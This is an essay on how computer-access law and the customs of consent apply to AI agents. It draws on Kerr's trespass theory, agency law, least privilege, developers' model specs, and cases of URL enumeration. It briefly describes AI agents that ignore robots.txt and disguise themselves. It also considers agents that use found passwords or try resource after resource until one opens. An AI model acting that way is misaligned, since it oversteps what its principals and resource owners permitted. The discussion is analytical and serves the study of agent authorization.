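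Kerr concludes that people's use of the word "authorized" does not measure trespass norms, because people would want at least some punishment for a real trespass. That is reasonable, but the answers also suggest that ordinary people hold the property view, that an employer's rules settle what is authorized, and just don't think every breach should be a crime. A theory based on shared attitudes can't easily dismiss this second reading.

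Kerr wants judges to choose the best rules as a matter of policy, hoping that their decisions will help norms form. This is sensible advice, but it means that for now the rules come from judges rather than custom. It is also open to Kerr's own earlier complaint about judges choosing after the fact which restrictions count. He replies that authentication is a fairly clear and stable line once courts adopt it, and that *Morris* shows they can apply trespass norms to new facts. He also concedes that the alternative, striking down or narrowing computer-access laws for vagueness, "retains significant force".

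Written Description's *Consent and authorization under CFAA* (2016) discusses the law professor James Grimmelmann's distinction between consent that an owner has actually given, expressly or by implication, and consent that the law imposes regardless of what the owner wanted. Lennon's case was about the first kind, and Kerr's rule for IP blocks is an example of the second. But the post points out that people disagree about what the law should allow, so users still get no advance notice of what access is permitted.

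Kerr relies on the intent requirement to protect people who could not have known that they were trespassing. For example, a former employee who has not heard that her account is closed commits no crime by using it. On his reading, however, prosecutors need not show that the defendant knew the access was legally unauthorized. The requirement therefore protects people who are mistaken about the facts, but unsettled norms still put at risk those who know every relevant fact and misjudge the custom.

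In *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, Sacharoff makes the broader objection that the faults critics find in the CFAA, such as criminalizing ordinary conduct and inviting arbitrary enforcement, come from trespass law itself. If so, a better understanding of trespass will not remove them.

### Visitors at machine speed

AI agents make the problem of changing norms worse. Pattison and colleagues describe how the old customs of automated access quickly broke down after early AI agents began ignoring robots.txt and disguising themselves. Reports of huge increases in traffic followed, and many website owners began denouncing all automated visitors as malicious. When people started running agents through their own browsers, the head of product at X threatened to ban users who tried it. A court looking for a shared understanding in 2026 would find two sides that each think the other is breaking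 the rules.

Kerr thought that a request from a bot is "ultimately a request from a person". This is a good answer to who is responsible for the request, but it does not show that custom allows a person to send any number of requests. The customs of the front porch developed when each visit took somebody's time, so nobody needed a rule against thousands of visits an hour. Lennon's lawyer made a similar mistake when he argued that consent to one email implied consent to millions.

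Of the two tests in *Lennon*, Keene's is more useful for agents. An agent that overloads a small website usually has a harmless purpose, such as comparing prices, so Jack's test might excuse it. Under Keene's test, the quantity and speed of its requests would be enough to exceed the implied license. Neither test deals well with a million agents that each open three pages for a different user, because the server may fail even though no single agent has done anything unusual.

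Pattison and colleagues argue that norms made for scrapers do not fit these agents, because an agent can do exactly what its user could have done by hand. They propose that people allowed to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Agents would disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms would disclose how they treat agents. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means.

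These proposals describe what the custom should be, from the consumer's side, so they are not evidence that such a license already exists. The disclosure rule would fit an implied license well, since a visitor who knocks lets the householder see who is there. The limit on restrictions goes much further, because a householder can put up a sign against peddlers for no reason at all, but under this proposal a platform could not bar agents without a reason.

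Kadaboina would largely replace custom with explicit terms. Under his protocol, which is for agents that call other agents or software tools, the called service publishes its rules in machine-readable form. The calling agent records whether it understands and accepts each clause, and before each action it records which clause it checked and why it went ahead. An agent could actually read the terms, whereas Kadaboina found that people typically spent under four seconds on the screen when he built a system to track their acceptance of terms of service.

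Kadaboina's protocol reverses the default in *Field*, where an owner who did not opt out had licensed the copying. Under the protocol, an agent may not call a service without a record of consent, so it needs what von Wright calls strong permission. This would remove much of the guesswork where both sides adopt the protocol, although the records consist of the agent's own account of its reasoning. The protocol does not help with an ordinary web page or shared folder whose owner has published no such rules.

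### The custom view on the five cases

A shop's public product page is like a flower shop with its door open, and by custom visitors have permission to read the price. This is a stronger claim than the public-website view makes, since under the public-website view nobody needs permission. An agent that opens the page for a shopper probably has the same license, as long as it doesn't open the page often enough to strain the server.

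Once the owner has warned a visitor to stay away, the custom view gives different answers for shops and websites. A customer told to leave a shop must go. But Kerr thinks that forbidding one person to read a published web page is like forbidding one person to read a published newspaper, so returning to the page is not trespass. That may be the right rule for a criminal statute, but it is unconvincing as an account of consent, because people infer a license only when the owner hasn't spoken, and here the owner has told the visitor to stay away.

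In the case of the changed number, much depends on whether the site required a login, as it does under the public-website view. If no login was required, Kerr thinks that anyone may open the record. If one was required, the customer has arguably gone beyond what the login was for. Many people would probably say that she should not read a stranger's order history in either case. Jack's question leads to the same answer, since she could hardly expect the shop to agree if she asked.

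Kerr sides with the user whose login opens more than it should, because an owner who grants an account lets its holder use it for any reason. But one of his own examples suggests otherwise. A man gave his employee a house key to feed his pets, and a court held that the employee trespassed when he used it to enter for another reason. People in most offices also understand that a personnel folder is private even if they can open it. It is less clear whether that understanding extends to an agent told to search the whole drive, because offices have had little time to develop customs for agents.

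A password found in a file is like a house key found on the street. The key opens the door, but finding it does not give anyone permission to enter. Kerr would allow the agent to use the password only on the account holder's behalf, and a principal who does not know the password is there has not asked the agent to log in anywhere.

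## The view that an AI agent's permission comes from its task

On the fifth view, an agent's permission comes from the task its principal gave it. The agent may use only what the task covers, and only if the principal was entitled to use it. In the opening example, the agent may read last quarter's sales reports because somebody asked for a summary of them. It may not read the personnel files, even though the same login opens them, because the summary doesn't require them.

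The view can be written compactly. Let *P* be the resources that the principal is entitled to use and to let others use, and *T* the resources that the task covers. The agent may then use

$$M = P \cap T$$

The formula does not include the resources that the agent can *reach*, so an unlocked folder adds nothing to *M*, though a locked one may stop the agent from finishing its job. The view mainly concerns what the people involved have agreed to and how an agent should behave. It leaves open whether an agent that goes beyond its task has caused anyone to commit a crime.

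### The errand in agency law

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long had to decide which acts a task authorizes. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, relies on § 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules. It gives an agent authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone sent to an auction to buy a painting may register as a bidder and arrange delivery without instructions about either, but may not also buy a sculpture. The agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, which the literal wording of the request does not always settle.

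The same reasoning applies to accounts. Wu quotes Kerr's remark that an account gives rights to the account holder "and her agents", and adds that the agents' rights are narrower because they extend only as far as the task. For example, an assistant sent to fetch one report from a drive is not free to browse the other folders, even if the manager who sent the assistant is free to open every folder. Under the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a master was similarly liable for what a servant did on an errand but not for the servant's independent "frolic".

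The law treats an AI agent as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this legal sense, because a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. Wu concludes that only the company providing the AI agent can hold delegated authority or exceed it. That matters for deciding whom to sue, but a developer can still use the rule to describe how an AI agent should act.

Wu's own proposal starts from the same rule as the task view but is more permissive. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's authorization under the CFAA, unless the provider used the session for a project of its own. Suppose the sales agent opens the personnel folder to be thorough, and the manager it works for could have opened the folder herself. The provider gains nothing, so Wu's presumption would treat the access as authorized to the same extent as the manager's would have been. The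 task view would not permit it, because reading the files was neither necessary nor incidental to summarizing sales. Both conclusions can be right, because Wu's presumption concerns a federal crime and the task view concerns what the manager asked for.

### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder defended a similar default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so a system refuses every request that nobody has approved. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access, the person who needs it complains and the administrator fixes the problem. If the system instead admits everyone it does not exclude, a forgotten exclusion lets people in and may go unnoticed because nobody complains. A companion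 principle, least privilege, gives each user and program only the privileges that the job requires.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for system designers, and applying their default to an agent's own conduct extends it. A conventional program does only what its code makes it do, so asking it not to open a file would be pointless. But an agent chooses its actions as it works, so a developer can train it to treat a folder as closed until the task gives a reason to open it. That restraint is most useful where an administrator has made a mistake, because there may be no other safeguard.

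The principles also create a difficulty for the task view. In an organization that followed them perfectly, nothing would open for the agent unless somebody had decided that the agent needed it, so an open folder would be good evidence of permission. The better an organization's access controls are, the stronger the evidence of permission from an unguarded path. But an agent usually cannot tell how good the controls are from the fact that a folder opens.

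### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the rules the company wants its models to follow. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents on September 12, 2025. These principles compare the model to a consultant working under a scope of work, "authorized to act only with explicit or implicit agreement" with the user on actions, subgoals and costs. This is close to requiring strong permission, although "implicit" leaves room for inference.

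In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) required the model and the user to share an understanding of which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Acceptable side effects include the data and access the work requires, which a good scope keeps to a minimum. The model had to stay within the scope even if leaving it seemed to be in the user's best interest. If it could not finish the task within the scope, it was supposed to tell the user and ask for a broader one. Any sub-agents it started had to work under the same limits.

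The 2025 text had no rule specifically about a password found in a file, but several of its rules are relevant. It forbade the model to pursue "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as a goal of its own, and it listed "expanding permissions to systems or data" among the side effects to minimize. It also prohibited hacking without explicit authorization. A note beside the password saying to log in would not normally change this, because file contents and tool results had no authority over the model by default. But OpenAI clarified in the same revision that relevant tool outputs may sometimes carry implicit authority, if following them fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

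On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement, in which the company promises clearer guidance on using judgment in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human direction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness does not mean literal obedience. A model comparing job offers may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Similarly, an agent unsure whether its task covers a folder could list the folders it thinks are covered before opening them.

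The revision also includes clearer guidance on authorization, according to Infobae, and it moves the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, dislikes the change but mentions an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. On the task view, the change is defensible if it lets users accept side effects only on their own files or money, which they are entitled to risk, and not on behalf of other people.

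Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorized to do as one standard of a good professional. Thezvi describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Under both approaches, the model has to work out whether its task covers a folder that no one has mentioned.

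These documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their agents do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision.

### The case for treating access as authority

Some security engineers would find it odd to separate what a program is able to open from what it is permitted to open. In most systems, a program names a file and the system checks whether the program's user has permission. In capability-based security, a program can use a file only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. A program that holds a capability can also pass it on. Holding the reference is the authority to use the file, so the way to keep a program away from a file is to not give it the reference.

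This argument is good where somebody deliberately handed over each reference, but it gives little support to an agent with a broad login. Engineers value capabilities partly as a way to avoid giving a program broad permissions that apply whatever it is doing. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a system directory to record usage statistics. A user who was not allowed to write there told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a reference to the billing file, which he did not have.

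An agent whose login opens the whole shared drive is in the same position as the compiler. A proponent of capability-based security should want the agent to receive a reference to the sales folder alone. OpenAI named capability-based security and least privilege as models for its narrow scopes.

Even a credential that somebody granted on purpose doesn't settle everything an agent may do. Kadaboina points out that authentication can establish that an agent may call a data-analysis service without establishing whether it may keep the results after the session or combine them with another client's. The service's rules may attach such conditions to a call that the credential allows.

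A related argument is that a deployer states what is allowed by setting up an agent's environment. This argument has considerable merit, because written instructions are always incomplete, and a person who builds a workspace with three folders for one job has probably decided that the agent may use all three. OpenAI accepted in its 2025 text that product design can establish a scope. In its example, a user who has chosen to apply code changes automatically asks for a repair, and the model edits the code without asking again.

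How much a setting shows about permission depends on what the person was deciding when they chose it. Someone who turns on automatic changes is deciding about changes to code. Someone who gives an agent an employee's existing login may only be trying to save time, without ever having seen a list of what the login opens. The deployer is responsible for that carelessness and has little cause to complain if the agent wastes an hour in the wrong folder. The employees whose files are in the folder did not configure anything, so the argument that the setting gave permission is much weaker against them.

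### When the agent should ask

An agent that asked about every file would be of little use, and less safe than it seems, because people who are constantly asked for approval learn to give it without reading the requests. OpenAI's 2025 text gave this as a reason not to make scopes too narrow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

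Agency law resolves much of the problem by allowing acts "incidental" to the task. An AI agent looking for last quarter's reports may open several files in the sales folder to find the right ones, as a human assistant would, without seeking approval for each. It should ask when something, such as a folder labeled "Personnel", gives it reason to think it is going beyond the task. Some cases are less clear, because an agent may have to open a file called "Q3 final" to learn that it is a disciplinary report. The sensible course is then to stop reading and leave the contents out of the summary.

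The word "necessary" is more likely than "incidental" to justify too much access. If the sales summary requires commission figures that are only in the personnel folder, opening the folder is necessary to finish the task. An agent that reasoned from necessity alone could justify almost any access in the same way, including logging in with somebody else's password. The agency rule avoids this result because it limits the agent to what it reasonably understands the principal to want. A manager who wants a summary may not want the agent to read salary records to produce it. OpenAI's 2025 text was clearer on this point, since it treated a task that could not be finished within the scope as a reason to ask for approval.

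In *Zefer*, the First Circuit objected to making visitors guess what an owner wants. That objection has less force for an agent, which often has a principal who can answer in a minute. If nobody is available, as in an overnight run, the agent can finish the rest of the work and report what it left out. This may delay the principal by a day, which matters, but the principal can usually recover from a delay, while nobody can undo the reading of a confidential file.

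Asking the principal for permission does not help if the principal has no right to grant it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, defend a qualified right for account holders to use automated proxies, but only within the user's "existing contractual and technical permissions". Because the limit includes contractual permissions, a working login does not settle what the user can delegate. The right also does not cover exposing other people's data outside the task. Zhang and Xu add that some risks of automation fall on platforms and other users, so an agent's provider may have too little incentive to prevent them.

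For example, a manager might tell an agent to read a colleague's private mailbox, which a shared login opens. The task explicitly covers the mailbox, but the manager may not be entitled to read it. In that case, the mailbox is in *T* but not in *P* in the formula. An agent often cannot check this, so it normally has to take its principal's word for ordinary requests. When a request plainly concerns someone else's private material, the agent should ask what entitles the principal to see it, and should not treat a successful login as proof of entitlement.

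### What carries over from computer-access law

Many of the arguments for reading the CFAA narrowly, including lenity and fair notice, are about punishment. A developer who trains an agent to leave a folder closed isn't punishing anyone, and if the agent is too cautious, the user gets a question or an incomplete summary. Doubt about what a statute means can therefore be a good reason to acquit a defendant without being a reason for an agent to go ahead.

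Fair notice still matters for the people behind the agent. Wu argues that without a presumption in favor of the user's agent, criminal liability could depend on facts that no party can see at the moment of access, such as which machine is running the software. This supports a lenient rule about who is liable, which is compatible with a stricter rule about what developers should build.

*Van Buren*'s treatment of purpose does not carry over to agents, because nobody in that case disputed that the sergeant was entitled to the records. On the task view, an agent's permission to open a file comes from its task, so it has no permission to open a file that does not serve the task. A closer comparison is the valet in Justice Thomas's dissent, who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. The majority refused to read the CFAA as punishing everyone who acts like that valet, but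 it did not suggest that the customer had agreed to the joyride.

The argument about public pages, by contrast, does not depend on anyone facing prison. Training agents to obey every website owner's objection could create the "information monopolies" that Berzon feared in *hiQ* even if no one were prosecuted, especially if a few developers supplied most of the agents. The law's treatment of public pages therefore carries over to agents. Anyone may read a shop's public price list, so a principal is entitled to use it, and an agent that needs a price does not need separate permission from the shop.

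Taken literally, fail-safe defaults would give the opposite result, because an agent could not follow a link until the site's owner had approved it. That rule would be much stricter than the one people follow and would make agents nearly useless for research. The default makes sense inside an organization, where someone decides who needs which files. On the public web, an owner who publishes a page has already decided to let people read it.

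### The task view on the five cases

An agent comparing prices for a shopper may open a shop's product page, because the shopper could open it without asking anyone and reading it is part of the task. An agent doing the same shopper's taxes has no reason to open the page. If it does, it wastes the shopper's time but doesn't wrong the shop.

The task view does not by itself settle whether an agent may return after the shop has warned the visitor to stay away. If the warning went to the principal, the agent can do no more than the principal could, and the views differ on what the principal could do. The principal's instruction cannot replace the shop's consent. An agent that knows about the warning should therefore tell its principal before going back, since the principal may not know about it and would bear most of the legal risk.

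The case of the changed number is easier to decide on this view than on the code-based view. An agent sent to fetch a customer's order from the web address ending in 1041 has no reason to try 1042. Even if the customer tells it to, the agent lacks permission, because she has no right to share another person's order history. The agent could try 1042 if the shop had hired its principal to test the site for this kind of flaw.

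When its login also opens an unrelated folder, the agent should do its task and leave that folder closed. It can report this access so that an administrator can correct the setting or confirm that it is intentional. If the principal said to search "the whole drive", the instruction covers the folder, but the principal may not know what is on the drive, so the agent should ask before opening anything that looks private.

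Permission to read a file does not include permission to use a password in it. The agent may log in if its task involves the system the password opens, and if the principal is entitled to share the account and supplied the password for that purpose. If the agent comes across the password while stuck on something else, and the password would solve the problem, that is a reason to ask the principal about it. If the system belongs to someone else, the principal's approval may not be enough.

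## Resources left open by mistake

An agent that finds an unexpected folder open can often ask its principal about it. Someone who finds an open page on the internet usually has nobody to ask, and the page may be open only because its owner tried to close it and failed. The views differ most on such mistakes. On a strict code-based view, a visitor who meets no barrier has circumvented nothing, while on the property view, an owner who leaves a page open by mistake has not agreed to let anyone in.

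Two real cases involved people who changed numbers in web addresses, as the customer does when she tries 1042 instead of 1041. A court sentenced a man to 41 months in prison in one case, and the police dropped the other within a month.

### AT&T's login page

In 2010, people who bought an iPad with a cellular connection had to open an account with AT&T and log in with an email address and password. To save them typing, AT&T programmed its servers to recognize the number of the iPad's SIM card, the chip that connects it to the network, and fill in the email address automatically. The web address of each customer's login page included this number, so anyone who requested a page with a valid number got a form with a customer's email address already filled in.

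*United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014) describes how Daniel Spitler, while trying to use an iPad SIM card and AT&T's $30 data plan in another device, changed one digit of the SIM card's ID number and saw a stranger's email address. He wrote a program, which he called an "account slurper", to repeat the request with other numbers. Andrew Auernheimer, whom he knew only from internet chat rooms, helped him improve it. Between June 5 and June 8, the program collected 114,000 email addresses.

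While the program was still collecting addresses, Auernheimer emailed journalists about it. Some contacted AT&T, which fixed the problem immediately. He also gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker to make his story credible, and Gawker published an article with redacted images of a few of the addresses.

Federal prosecutors in Newark, New Jersey, charged Auernheimer with conspiring to violate § 1030(a)(2) and with identity fraud. They made the conspiracy charge a felony by alleging that the access furthered a violation of New Jersey's computer-crime law. In *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2012), Judge Wigenton refused to dismiss the indictment. A jury convicted him on both counts, and she sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

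In April 2014 the Third Circuit threw out Auernheimer's conviction because New Jersey was the wrong place to try him. The Constitution requires a trial where the crime happened, and the acts that make up this offense are accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. Spitler had been in California, Auernheimer in Arkansas, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. Prosecutors pointed out that about 4,500 of the email addresses belonged to people in New Jersey, but Congress had defined the offense by what the offender does, not by its effects on the people whose information he takes.

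The court therefore never decided whether the access was authorized, but it did comment on the missing barrier in a footnote. New Jersey's law required prosecutors to prove that someone had circumvented a code-based or password-based barrier, and they had offered no evidence that the slurper breached one. Chagares wrote that it had "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published". The footnote gives the code-based view of the CFAA only limited support, because it concerns New Jersey law and the court expressly left the question open even under that law.

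The government argued that the pair had broken code-based restrictions, and two features of AT&T's system might qualify. Its servers answered only browsers that identified themselves as iPads, so Spitler had to change how his browser identified itself. But that check concerned the type of device, not who was using it, and the servers did not verify what the browser reported. The SIM number is a better candidate, because it belonged to one customer and AT&T used it to recognize her. Still, AT&T also required a password to open an account. The slurper never got past the password, but it could collect the email addresses without one.

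"Published" seems right as a description of the technology, but it is a much weaker account of consent, because nobody at AT&T had decided to show customers' email addresses to strangers, and Spitler had concluded early on that he was looking at a security flaw. Like the patients in Kerr's hospital example, the customers whose addresses he collected had no way to secure the page. Kerr argued Auernheimer's appeal.

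### Seven thousand documents in Nova Scotia

The Canadian province of Nova Scotia had a website for documents released under its freedom-of-information law. The same server also held files for people who had asked to see the government's records about themselves. According to EFF (2018), the documents' addresses were nearly identical, differing only in a number at the end. In March 2018 a 19-year-old in Halifax started from a number he knew, changed it, and downloaded everything he could reach. Global News reports that he obtained about 7,000 documents, about 250 of which contained highly sensitive personal information.

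The Canadian in the BBC's *No charges for Canadian who downloaded 7,000 government files* says that on April 11 fifteen police officers raided the home he shared with his parents and siblings, seized the household's electronics and arrested him. Provincial employees had put the private files on the site by mistake but told the police that someone had "hacked" it, according to the Cape Breton Spectator's *Docs Show How Provincial Employees Cried ‘Hack,’ Misled Halifax Cops* (2018). The man had earlier paid for information through the same site, so the province already had his name and address. The premier called the downloading "stealing", though iNFOnews reports that the premier later backed away from the word.

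The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2018) urged Nova Scotia not to prosecute a Halifax teenager for unauthorized use of a computer, an offense under section 342.1 of Canada's Criminal Code. Police ended the investigation on May 7, having found "no grounds to lay charges" (rdnewsnow, *Police drop privacy-breach case against Halifax teen*, 2018). A police superintendent explained in a statement quoted by The Coast that the teenager "did not have intent to commit a criminal offence".

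The police cleared him because of his state of mind, without deciding whether an unprotected address amounts to permission. His state of mind is also the main difference from the AT&T case. He said he was only trying to download public information, and more than nine in ten of the documents he got were public. A visitor whose first guesses all return published documents has decent reason to expect that the next one will be published too. Spitler, by contrast, got a stranger's email address from every valid number except his own.

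EFF considers it absurd to charge someone with downloading public records that were available to anyone. EFF is correct about the great majority of the documents on any view. But for the other 250, EFF assumes that an owner makes a record public by putting it in the wrong place, which is the disputed question.

### Laws that require a breached barrier

Some legislatures have settled by statute what American courts are still arguing about. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right", but Article 2 lets them limit the offense to access gained "by infringing security measures". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, critics of a broad offense had pointed out that some intrusions endanger nobody and that some help to uncover security flaws, so a range of countries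 preferred a narrower offense.

According to the report, even under the broad version, access to a system that permits "free and open access by the public" is with right, and whoever maintains a public website implicitly consents to visits from any other web user. This is closer to Breyer's reasoning in *3Taps*, that the owner had authorized everyone, than to Berzon's in *hiQ*, that nobody needed authorization. It does not settle whether access to a page left open by mistake is also with right, because a system can "permit" access either by design or by failing to prevent it.

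The European Union made the treaty's option part of its minimum requirement. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish access to information systems without right when it is committed by "infringing a security measure", except in minor cases. A European Parliament summary describes the directive as setting minimum rules, so member states may presumably also punish access to unprotected systems.

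Several German-speaking countries have kept the narrow offense. Switzerland's code, as droit-bilingue.ch reproduces it, covers only a system "specially secured to prevent his access". Austria's applies only if the offender overcomes a specific security measure and has one of several harmful intentions, according to JUSLINE's *§ 118a StGB Widerrechtlicher Zugriff auf ein Computersystem*.

Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code treats the owner's wishes and the barrier as separate requirements. In the English translation in the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime legislation* (2016), a person who unlawfully obtains data commits the offense only if the data were "not intended for him" and were specially secured, and he got around that security. An employee who reads an unprotected personnel folder may well be reading data not intended for him, but he has not committed this offense.

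In *Strafverfahren u.a. wegen Ausspähens von Daten, Datenveränderung und Computerbetrugs* (2015), Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), overturned the conviction of a man who had spread malicious software to mine bitcoins on other people's computers. The trial court had not established which protection the software got past. Data qualify for legal protection only if their owner has shown an interest in secrecy by securing them. The security must be in place at the moment of the act, so adding a password after discovering a leak does not make earlier visits criminal.

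But the protection does not have to be strong. A system administrator at the health ministry in Berlin sold copies of officials' emails to a pharmacy lobbyist. The mailboxes had passwords, and the ministry had forbidden him to give himself access, but he could open any of them in a few clicks. The BGH (2020) upheld his conviction. It held that the protection need not work against the particular offender. It also held that the offense excludes only trivial cases and those where anybody could get through easily. Evading purely organizational rules or a registration requirement is not enough to commit the offense.

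On this reading, a barrier such as a password counts partly because it shows that the owner wants secrecy, and a weak password shows this about as well as a strong one. The German test is therefore less technical than it looks, and it gives owners less reason to improve their security than Kerr hoped his rule would.

### Modern Solution

A later German case tested how weak a password can be and still count as protection. Modern Solution sold software that let small online shops offer their goods on large marketplaces such as Otto and Kaufland. The software sent customer data from all the shops to a single database. The database password was the same for every shop and was stored unencrypted in a program file that anyone could download. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that this exposed the names, addresses and account details of about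 700,000 shoppers.

A freelance IT consultant discovered the problem in 2021 while examining the software for one of the shops. When Modern Solution did not cooperate, he went to a blogger to put pressure on the company. Modern Solution closed the gap and reported both of them to the authorities. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger, but in October 2021 police searched the consultant's home and took all his work equipment.

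The courts disagreed at first. In June 2023 the local court in Jülich refused to try him because the company had not effectively protected the data. A month later the regional court in Aachen ordered a trial, reasoning that a password is sufficient protection and that he could have retrieved this one only by decompiling the program, or converting it back into readable code. He testified that he had only opened the file in a text editor and seen the password in plain text. Prosecutors did not disprove this, but it did not change the result. The Jülich court convicted and fined him in January 2024, the Aachen court dismissed his appeal that November, and the Higher Regional Court in Cologne found no legal error in July 2025. On September 15, 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court issued a final decision declining to hear his complaint, without giving reasons.

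The case involves both a password stored in a file and a login that gives access to too much data. The password makes the conviction fairly easy to understand, since nobody who finds one can think that the system behind it is open to everyone. But the consultant's client had received this password as part of the software, so that the software could connect to the database. The consultant argued that the data were therefore intended for him. Outsiders could tell from the password that they were not allowed in, but a shop's own consultant could not tell from it that he would also find every other shop's customer data there.

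The Aachen court partly dealt with this difficulty when it observed that he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realized he was seeing customer data he was not supposed to see, but he took screenshots instead. A rule that requires stopping at that point is hard on people who need proof of a flaw that a company won't fix, but it is sensible to build into an agent, which may not know what a folder contains until it has opened it. Under American law, stopping may come too late. Chagares notes that the offense in § 1030(a)(2)(C) is complete even if the offender never looks at the information and destroys it immediately. An American defendant who opened the file in good faith would have to rely on the intent requirement.

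Under § 202a, the young man in Nova Scotia would probably have committed no offense even if he had wanted the private files, because they had no protection. The AT&T case is harder to predict, because a German court would have to decide whether a long number and a browser-type check show an interest in keeping the data secret, and whether anyone could easily have got past them.

### The British rule

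A person can commit an offense under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 without bypassing a barrier. Section 1 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that it is. Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from somebody who is.

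This rule comes close to requiring what von Wright calls strong permission, although consent can be implied, as the court accepted in *Lennon*. An open path is then only evidence that may help to show that the owner consented, or that the visitor honestly thought so. Auernheimer would have a poor defense under this rule, but the young man in Nova Scotia would have a good one, because he apparently did not know that some of the files were private.

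The British rule protects people whose data an owner has carelessly exposed, but it makes a visitor's liability depend on what the owner wanted and what the visitor knew, which others have to reconstruct afterwards. The German rule gives the visitor a visible sign, but it leaves the careless owner's customers to rely on other remedies, if they have any. The German approach is probably better for a criminal statute, for the reasons of fair notice that Kerr gives. But the British definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by permission, and under it, how strongly an open path counts as evidence of permission becomes an important practical question.

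### How much an open folder reveals

That strength depends on how often owners make mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how. Let *W* mean that the owner wants this reader to have a folder, and *O* that the folder opens:

$$P(W \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(O \mid W)\,P(W) + P(O \mid \neg W)\,P(\neg W)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organization has 1,000 folders and intends a particular reader to have access to 100 of them. The reader can open 90 of those 100, plus 45 (5%) of the other 900, which were left open by mistake. The reader can therefore open 135 folders, of which 90, or 67%, are permitted. If 30% of the other 900 were left open by mistake, that would be 270 folders, and the chance that an open folder is permitted would fall to 25%.

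In both organizations, the reader sees the same thing, a folder that opens. With these figures, the chance drops to one half once the error rate reaches 10%. A reader who wants to be 95% sure needs an error rate of about half a percent.

The share of folders meant for the reader matters just as much, and the reader often knows something about it. A folder labeled "Personnel" is less likely than the average folder to be meant for an agent that summarizes sales. A page on a shop's public website is very likely to be meant for everyone. The table varies both assumptions and keeps the same invented figure of 90% for the share of permitted resources that open.

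| Share meant for this reader | Share of the rest open by error | Chance that an open one is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% (a folder labeled "Personnel") | 5% | 15% |
| 90% (a page on a public website) | 5% | 99% |

This is a good reason to treat the open web differently from a company's shared drive. At the same 5% error rate, there is hardly any doubt that a public page was meant to be open, but a great deal of doubt that a personnel folder was.

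A 67% chance that the owner meant to share a folder does not amount to permission, and a reader who always goes ahead at those odds will be wrong one time in three. If the reader could only open the folder or leave it, opening it would make sense only if the harm of a wrongful reading were less than twice the benefit of a rightful one. An agent can usually ask instead, and asking about a folder it does not need has little downside.

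### Searching until something opens

The calculation so far is about a single folder that the reader has picked in advance. An agent that is stuck may instead try one resource after another until something opens. Suppose that it tries 20 resources, all of them forbidden, and that each is open by error 5% of the time. The chance that at least one opens is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So an agent that keeps looking will get in nearly two-thirds of the time, even though its owner has not approved any of the ways in. If the error rate is 30%, it will almost always get in.

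Finding an open resource by trying 20 is therefore weak evidence of permission. If the owner had meant the agent to have one of the 20, and permitted resources opened 90% of the time, the chance of finding at least one open would be 96%, only 1.5 times the 64% chance if all 20 were forbidden. A single folder picked in advance is 18 times as likely to open if it is permitted as if it is forbidden (90% against 5%). The agent may still learn something from which resource opened, for example if its name matches the task.

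This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often are not. One convenience feature exposed all 114,000 of AT&T's email addresses, and one shared password exposed the customers of every shop that used Modern Solution's software. If a single setting controlled all 20 resources and was wrong 5% of the time, the chance of finding any of them open would be only 5%, but if one was open, all of them would be. An agent that finds ten neighboring folders open should not count them as ten separate signs of permission, since one mistake could explain them all.

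### What real figures can supply

Resources are commonly left open by mistake. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of security risks in web applications, ranks broken access control first in its Top 10:2025. The category covers failures that let users do things they should not be permitted to do, such as reading another customer's record by changing a number in a request.

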